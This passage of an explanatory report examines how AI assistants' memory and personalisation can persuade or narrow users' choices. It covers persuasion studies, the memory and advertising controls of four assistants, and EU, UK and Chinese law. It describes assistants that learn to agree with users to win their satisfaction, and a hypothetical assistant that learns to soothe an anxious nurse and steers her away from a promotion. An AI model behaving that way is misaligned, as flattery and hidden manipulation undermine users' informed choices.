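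Part of the difference in opinion change may be a statistical artefact. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. This looks like persuasion after a conversation with a model that disagrees with them, and like resistance after one with a model that agrees. Eder and colleagues checked that few people had started at the very end of the scale, but that addresses a different problem, and they had no group that answered twice without a conversation. The average shift of about 0.2 points towards the model's side, on a five-point scale, is more trustworthy because the artefact should roughly cancel out across all participants.

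If the pattern holds and people place more trust in an assistant that agrees with them, any assistant that learns from user satisfaction would tend to learn to agree. Its users would then hear fewer of the arguments that might have changed their minds, so they would have less occasion to reconsider their beliefs even though nobody had persuaded them of anything.

### How much personal information adds to persuasion

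An assistant could also use information about people to push them towards a view or a purchase. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provided some of the first evidence on this, from 1,788 people and models that are now very old. GPT-3 wrote iPhone adverts for different personalities, such as "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and participants said which they found more effective.

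In the largest of these studies, with 471 people, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted had a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the advert tailored to extraverts. The effects were smaller for conscientiousness (0.20) and openness (0.16), and absent for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had tailored the adverts to personality types made no detectable difference.

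People can find an advert effective without acting on it. In one study, people were willing to pay $33 more for the iPhone in an advert aimed at extraverts for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. In a later, preregistered study where each person saw only one iPhone advert, adverts that matched the person's personality still got better ratings (an effect of 0.25), but the effect on willingness to pay was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

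Most of these studies also compared messages that suited the reader with messages written for somebody else. This can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because a mismatched message may persuade less than a general one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested all three kinds in appeals for donations. Mismatched messages consistently did worst, and correctly personalised ones raised more than general ones in only one of its two studies.

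The largest experiment found a much smaller role for personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models that were trying to change their minds. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some had nine further facts, such as age and party.

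| What the researchers compared | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personal information, compared with none | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Choosing the replies that another model predicted would persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

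Personal information made the models more persuasive, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, but never by more than one point with any method. The effect was about a twentieth of the average conversation's. The other changes in the table had effects several times as large, and some reduced accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial shift in their views. On this evidence, a model's general persuasiveness is a greater concern than its access to people's age and party.

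*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of debates, can seem to contradict this. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), it found that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human debater without it. That figure combines the effect of personal information with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

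Personalisation may have added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment because even an ordinary chatbot learns a lot about someone during a conversation. Once a person has explained why they oppose a policy, the model can answer that objection without a profile. The profiles also contained nothing about when a person was tired or what frightened them, the kind of knowledge that makes the nurse's late-night assistant worrying. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about manipulation that exploits such weaknesses.

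A profile of someone's values might have more effect. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, built a system that picks the two user values most relevant to a question and emphasises them in its answer. If the nurse values security highly, the system's advice about the ward manager's job might dwell on the risk of leaving a post she knows.

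That could help her decide by her own standards, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that such answers are also likely to be more persuasive, and that no change to the method can separate the two effects. They did not test either effect on anyone's decisions. As a safeguard, they suggest telling users when an answer is tailored to their values. Matz and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough, since people preferred the matching adverts even when they knew about the matching.

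### Harms too slow for these experiments

The results of *Tailored to you* make large, fast effects on the registered outcomes unlikely. The researchers planned to include enough people for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.30, but ended up with slightly fewer participants. They could easily have missed smaller effects, which can build up.

If memory made people feel closer to a chatbot by an extra 0.02 points a day on a seven-point scale, the difference after five days would be 0.1 points, well within the trial's margin of error. After 100 days at the same rate, it would be two points. Effects seldom grow at a constant rate for that long, and this one may not exist, but a five-day trial can't distinguish a harmless assistant from one that changes people slowly.

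Averages can also hide a badly affected minority. If memory raised closeness by two points for 3% of people and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.06 points.

Longer trials may find other kinds of change. *Tailored to you* summarises an earlier trial, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, in which giving an AI access to past conversations had no effect on people's social or emotional health. It did make them more likely to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and to believe that AI could be conscious. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a friend may well question its advice less, though neither belief is itself a loss of autonomy.

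The five-day trial's design prevented or discouraged other harms. The researchers chose the topics, so nobody's interests could narrow. They instructed the model not to speculate about people's traits, so it was not supposed to infer that someone was anxious and treat them accordingly. The chatbot also did not learn which answers people thanked it for, as the nurse's assistant did when it came to reassure her.

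None of the experiments described here measured whether people stop considering options that their assistant no longer mentions, or whether they consult friends and colleagues less often. To measure this, researchers could switch memory on for a random half of a group of volunteers for a year and let everyone choose their own topics. Every few months, they could ask both halves whom they had last asked for advice and which jobs they would consider (for the nurse, whether these still included ward manager). They could also check which options the assistants had mentioned, then switch memory off and see whether people returned to any options they had stopped considering.

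## Which controls and legal rights keep personalisation in the user's hands?

In a year-long trial like that, the researchers would switch memory off, but at home the nurse has to do it herself, and the switch works differently in each app. If she turns memory off in ChatGPT, her old chats stay in her history, and ChatGPT can form new memories from them if she turns memory back on. Claude lets her pause memory, which keeps the notes but stops using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them.

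### What four assistants let people do in late 2026

The companies describe these controls on their own pages: OpenAI's memory guide and *Ads in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and Meta's instructions for deleting remembered details. OpenAI's memory guide doesn't state whether memory is on by default for personal accounts, but Popular Science's *How to turn off ChatGPT memory* describes it as on from the start. Features vary by plan and region, so many people won't have every control in the table.

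| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default for memory | On, according to Popular Science | On for personal plans, except for sensitive topics | On in the UK | Not given |
| See what it holds | Summary, possibly incomplete; sources under some answers | List of topics; links to past chats | Summary | List of saved details |
| Correct it | Edit the summary, or tell ChatGPT | Edit a topic, or tell Claude | Edit the summary | Delete the detail |
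| Switch it off | Yes, or use a temporary chat | Pause or reset, or use an incognito chat | Yes, or use a temporary chat | No general switch described; Incognito Chat saves nothing |
| Take it elsewhere | Ask what it remembers and copy the answer | Data export, or a copied summary | Data export | Data export |
| Use of chats for adverts | Free and Go plans only, with controls | Not mentioned | None at present | Yes, in most countries |

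Default settings matter most for what an assistant collects, because people rarely ask it to save anything. In both audits of ChatGPT's saved memories, users had explicitly requested fewer than one in 20. Claude also saves memories unprompted, but unless the user opts in, it leaves out topics such as health, race, religion, politics and gender identity. The first time it declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice offering to change the setting. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever its memory is on, and Google suggests using a temporary chat for anything people don't want it to remember.

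If the nurse told Claude about her anxiety, Claude would presumably treat this as health information and not save it. But the note "responds well to reassurance" doesn't mention an illness and looks like a communication preference, which Claude does save. Even a careful filter might therefore miss the note that caused the harm.

Some choices are also tied together. Google asks people separately before Gemini personalises its answers from their Gmail, photos or YouTube history. In March 2026, however, this feature required a setting called Keep Activity, which also lets Google train its models on people's chats. Someone who wanted Gemini to use her calendar therefore had to allow that training too. Google turns Keep Activity on by default for adults.

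All four companies let users read at least some of what the assistant has concluded about them. Anthropic promises that everything Claude remembers appears in its list of topics, but OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary can leave things out. Users can correct wrong entries in both. They will find it harder to tell which entries affected a particular answer. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply, and users can mark one as not relevant, but OpenAI acknowledges that the list may not show every factor.

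Gemini has a more revealing control. In the version Google described in March 2026 for paying US users, a person could select "Try without personalization" to get a second answer to the same question. If the nurse had done this with the ward manager's job, she might have seen the case for applying. One comparison wouldn't prove much, because a model's answers vary by chance, but three or four would be informative.

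None of these pages describes a way to limit a fact to certain subjects, such as using the nurse's diet for her own recipes but not for her patients' meals. The closest option is a project, a separate workspace with its own memory, which both Claude and ChatGPT offer. She could keep her clinical questions in one, but she would have to remember to open it.

Deleting one copy of a fact may not make an assistant forget it. To make ChatGPT forget her sore back, the nurse has to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. In Gemini, deleting a chat stops the assistant from personalising with it, but she must also disconnect any app that contains the same fact. Claude keeps the memory even after she deletes the chat it came from, so someone who moves from Gemini to Claude could easily delete a chat and wrongly believe that the assistant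 has forgotten it.

If the hospital provides the assistant, her employer has some of the controls too. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until an account owner allows it, and an owner who turns it off again deletes every member's memories at once. Owners can't read individual memories, but they can export incognito chats, which an employee might assume are private.

### Advertising

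Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December that year, it would use people's conversations with its AI to help choose which posts and adverts they see. Someone who chats about hiking might get adverts for boots. According to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot*, users could not opt out, although the policy did not apply in the UK, the European Union or South Korea.

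Under the heading "You're in Control", Meta's announcement points to its general advertising preferences, but also presents the choice between typing and speaking to the AI as a form of control. A more useful protection is Meta's promise not to use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to show people adverts, though it doesn't mention recommended posts. Meta has since added an Incognito Chat that saves nothing and runs in an environment that Meta says it cannot access. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that the mechanism for checking this has faced scrutiny.

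OpenAI began testing adverts on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026. Users can turn off advert personalisation entirely, or just stop OpenAI from using past chats and memory for it. In both cases, the current conversation still influences which adverts appear. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, OpenAI asks people to opt in before personalised adverts begin, though the article doesn't name the countries where this applies. OpenAI says it doesn't place adverts near conversations about health or politics, and that adverts don't affect ChatGPT's answers.

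People on the Free plan can remove adverts by accepting fewer messages and losing tools such as image generation. That gives them a real choice, but those who can't afford a subscription can avoid adverts only by using a worse assistant.

### Moving to another assistant

The nurse could switch to another assistant, but it would know nothing about her. Anthropic and Google both offer tools for transferring what the old assistant knows. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which then writes out what it knows about the user. The user copies the result into Claude. According to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, Gemini's import tool works in much the same way and also accepts a file of the user's entire chat history.

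The copied summary gives the user more control than the full chat history because it is in plain English and she copies it across herself. When she switches assistants, the nurse may read "responds well to reassurance" for the first time, and she can delete it before it reaches the new assistant. But the old assistant selects what goes into the summary, and may leave out exactly the patterns she would want to know about. The full chat history omits nothing, so it includes two months of late-night worrying from which Gemini could learn the same habit.

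Google gives conflicting information about who can use these tools. Its UK announcement offers them to all consumer accounts, but its page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists the UK among the places where they are unavailable.

### Whether people use the settings

Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American chatbot users. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5, averaging 2.4 for reviewing privacy policies or terms of service and 2.3 for feeling well informed about how chatbots handle data. Asked how likely they were to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, 41% answered "likely" or "very likely", 29% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and the rest were neutral.

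The true share who change anything is probably well below 41%. People tend to overstate how conscientious they will be, and the survey did not check what anyone did. Its participants, whom Gumusel and colleagues recruited through social media and friends, were also younger and better educated than Americans in general. People who used chatbots daily reported being more likely to adjust settings, which suggests that experience helps. But most ChatGPT users in Wang and colleagues' field study hadn't known the memory feature existed, so they couldn't have adjusted it.

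The survey also helps in judging which information to protect by default. It found that 95% of people hesitated to share credit card numbers and 91% social security numbers, which fits Anthropic's decision never to store such information. Medical information made 70% hesitate. But only 29% hesitated to share their political affiliation, 19% their religion and 12% their race, which Claude also leaves out by default. A single list of sensitive topics is therefore too cautious for many people, but it may still be right to have one, because those who do mind may have much more to lose if the information gets out.

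### Limits within which users may choose

A different approach is to limit personalisation in advance, which Kirk and colleagues propose doing in three tiers. The first contains restrictions that apply to everyone in a country or a bloc such as the EU, and that neither companies nor users can remove. In the second, each company adds its own restrictions or requirements. In the third, users tailor whatever remains.

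Suppose the nurse asks for brutally frank career advice. If the law allows it and the company permits harsh language, she gets it. If the company forbids insults, she gets frank advice without them. If she asks for something illegal, such as help forging a reference, her preferences make no difference.

This arrangement takes users little effort because they only have to think about the third tier, but it leaves them subject to choices made by governments and companies. A government could use the first tier to protect citizens from manipulation or to keep them from hearing criticism of the government. A company could describe a restriction as a safety measure when it mainly protects the company's reputation. Users can escape the second tier by switching companies, but not the first. Limits on what users may request also don't restrict what a company infers about them without their knowledge,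 which would need separate limits.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, offer a way to build such limits into the assistant's own decisions. Many systems combine an answer's qualities into a single score, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. Zhou and colleagues argue that some of these trade-offs are illegitimate, such as accepting a privacy violation because the answer is helpful. The system should first work out which constraints apply in the situation, then choose the best option that meets them.

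In the ward manager example, suppose the system predicts that the nurse would give 9 out of 10 to a soothing reply based on a note about her anxiety, and 6 to a balanced reply that ignores the note. If it subtracts two points for using health information, the soothing reply still scores higher, by 7 to 6. But if a rule excludes health information from career advice unless she has agreed to its use, the system can't choose the soothing reply, whatever its predicted score. The same method could apply stricter rules to sensitive traits than to a preference for short answers. Zhou and colleagues also treat asking a question as an option, so the assistant could ask whether she wants it to take her worries into account.

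The main drawback of a rigid rule is lost usefulness. Career advice sometimes should take a person's anxiety into account, and the rule would then lead to a worse answer or an extra question for the person to deal with. The system also has to identify the situation correctly, which Zhou and colleagues regard as a central difficulty. If it classifies a career question as "wellbeing", the rule won't apply.

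### Rule sets with a dial

Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, give users a more direct say over agents that act on their behalf. A user picks one or more ready-made sets of rules, for instance for a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and chooses how strictly each applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). Before the agent acts, a separate program compares the agent's plan with the chosen rules and can approve it, block it, suggest a change or ask the user. No setting can override a fixed minimum of ethical standards.

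If the nurse set a vegetarian rule to level 5, her grocery agent could not buy soup made with chicken stock. At level 2, it might buy the soup if the shop had nothing else. The dial lets her express how much she minds, which "I'm vegetarian" alone leaves out.

The proposal saves effort by letting people share, copy and adapt rule sets, but a user who adopts one would depend on whoever wrote it. A vegetarian rule set might also exclude leather shoes or recommend particular brands, especially since Watson and colleagues suggest that authors could charge for their rule sets. Reading every rule would take much of the effort that sharing saves. The extra checks also need more computing power, and an overcautious check would block things the user wanted. The levels between the extremes are open to interpretation, so two programs might differ in what they allow at level 3.

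Watson and colleagues report that their system cut harmful outputs by up to 98.3% on standard tests. Those tests measure whether an AI refuses harmful requests, not whether it gives a vegetarian the right food. Checking a plan before the agent carries it out also works best for actions rather than omissions. The check would catch the chicken stock, but it would be much less able to detect that an adviser had stopped mentioning promotions, unless a rule required the adviser to raise them.

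### Rights over profiles in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK kept a similar version after leaving. It defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. An assistant that works out what soothes the nurse is profiling her, even if it shows her no adverts.

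Under the GDPR, users can ask for a copy of their data, correct mistakes and, in many circumstances, have the data deleted. If a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" instead of consent, users can object, and the company must stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the data is used for direct marketing, the company must always stop when a user objects. Google accepts such requests through its help centre or a menu below Gemini's replies.

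These rights help the nurse less than they first appear to. She can correct a false claim that she is diabetic, but she can't use the same right against "responds well to reassurance", because it is true. The GDPR's strongest rule on automated decisions covers those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It probably doesn't apply here, because the assistant influenced her decision about becoming a ward manager but didn't make it.

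The nurse's right to take her data elsewhere is also limited. It covers data she has provided and, according to European regulators, data from observing her use of a service, but not the conclusions a company draws from either. She could therefore demand her chats but not the profile based on them, so the voluntary import tools help her more in this respect than the law does.

Companies usually need explicit consent to use data about health, religion, political opinions and some other protected categories. Consent has to be an active choice, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance doesn't count. Google's privacy notice lists consent as the legal basis for Gemini's memory in the EU and the UK, yet its UK announcement describes the setting as on by default, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports the same for Europe. A setting that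 is on by default is hard to reconcile with consent unless Google asks for agreement somewhere else, such as on a screen shown before the feature starts. The privacy notice also gives the use of past conversations for more relevant answers as an example of Google's legitimate interests, a separate legal basis, so users have to guess which of their rights apply.

### An option without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving people a way to turn personalisation off. It applies this rule to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling. On Facebook, for example, people can choose a feed that isn't based on their past behaviour.

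Whether the duty applies to a chatbot depends on what the chatbot is doing. The law defines a platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request, which hardly describes a private conversation. The duty is more likely to apply to search. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, but a service must also be designated. Even then, the duty concerns how a system selects and ranks information, so it would plausibly cover which restaurants ChatGPT shows the nurse first, but is much less likely to cover how gently the assistant talks to her about her career.

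China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, seem to go further. Companies must offer users either an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. If a user switches it off, the company must stop it immediately. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels used to target them. The rules apply to companies of any size, and their definition of algorithmic recommendation includes technology that generates content, so they arguably cover an assistant that tailors its replies.

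It is less clear how the right to delete labels applies to a memory written in ordinary sentences, or to a string of numbers that nobody can label. The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values. A user in China can tell an assistant to ignore who they are, but can't opt out of the values the state wants it to convey. Under Kirk and colleagues' scheme, those values would belong to the first tier.

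### The ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers techniques that work below people's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

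The nurse's case meets some of these conditions. She wasn't aware of the influence, and she might have applied for the job without it. But a company could say that its system merely learned to be kind, and a missed promotion may not count as significant harm. According to the law's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm, which helps her, but ordinary lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. The ban is better suited to an assistant that pushes a depressed user towards ruinous spending than to one that slowly narrows somebody's ambitions. It also gives users no setting they can change, since enforcement is up to the authorities.

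People in the UK, such as the nurse, have GDPR-style rights, but neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act protects them. Americans have less protection because, as Gumusel and colleagues note, the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, only state and sectoral rules.

Still, the law seems to affect what companies offer. Meta left out the EU and the UK when it began using AI chats for adverts, and OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Companies can have other reasons for a staggered launch, but privacy law is the most likely explanation when they repeatedly leave out the same places.

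### Who does the work

Most of these controls and rights require the user to act. She has to find the memory page, recognise a misleading note, delete it in up to five places, and perhaps write to the company. The objection is that this shifts responsibility to the person with the least time and information. When something goes wrong, the company can point out that a setting was available. A long list of settings may make things worse if it leads people to disclose more, as the tick boxes did in Brandimarte and colleagues' experiment.

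One reply is that good defaults can protect people who never open the settings. Claude, for example, doesn't store a user's religion by default. The GDPR supports this approach, as it requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. Defaults help most where users' interests are similar. Few people would object if advertisers' use of their chats, or an agent's access to their email, stayed off until they agreed. For actions that could expose private information, an agent can limit itself to asking the user when it detects a risk, provided it detects risks well.

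But no default suits everyone. Wang and colleagues' survey showed that some people want work topics left out of personalisation, while others want only work topics personalised. Leaving health information out of an assistant's memory by default protects people who would regret sharing it, but a diabetic who wants safe recipes will have to repeat her condition in every chat until she finds the setting. Companies also choose the defaults, and some choices earn them more than others.

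The reply is therefore strongest for data collection and advertising, where a cautious default does most users little harm and they can reverse it later. It is weaker for the content of advice. A default can stop an assistant from recording the nurse's anxiety, but whoever sets the default can't know that she wants both sides of the argument whenever she asks about her career. She has to tell the assistant that herself, and personalisation can increase her autonomy only if the assistant then acts on it.

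Companies could make even this easier by asking at a suitable moment. Claude's notice about sensitive topics appears when the subject comes up, so users don't have to search for the setting. But a similar notice would reach the nurse at one in the morning, when she is most likely to agree to anything that might comfort her. The assistant could leave the note unsaved overnight and ask her the next day.
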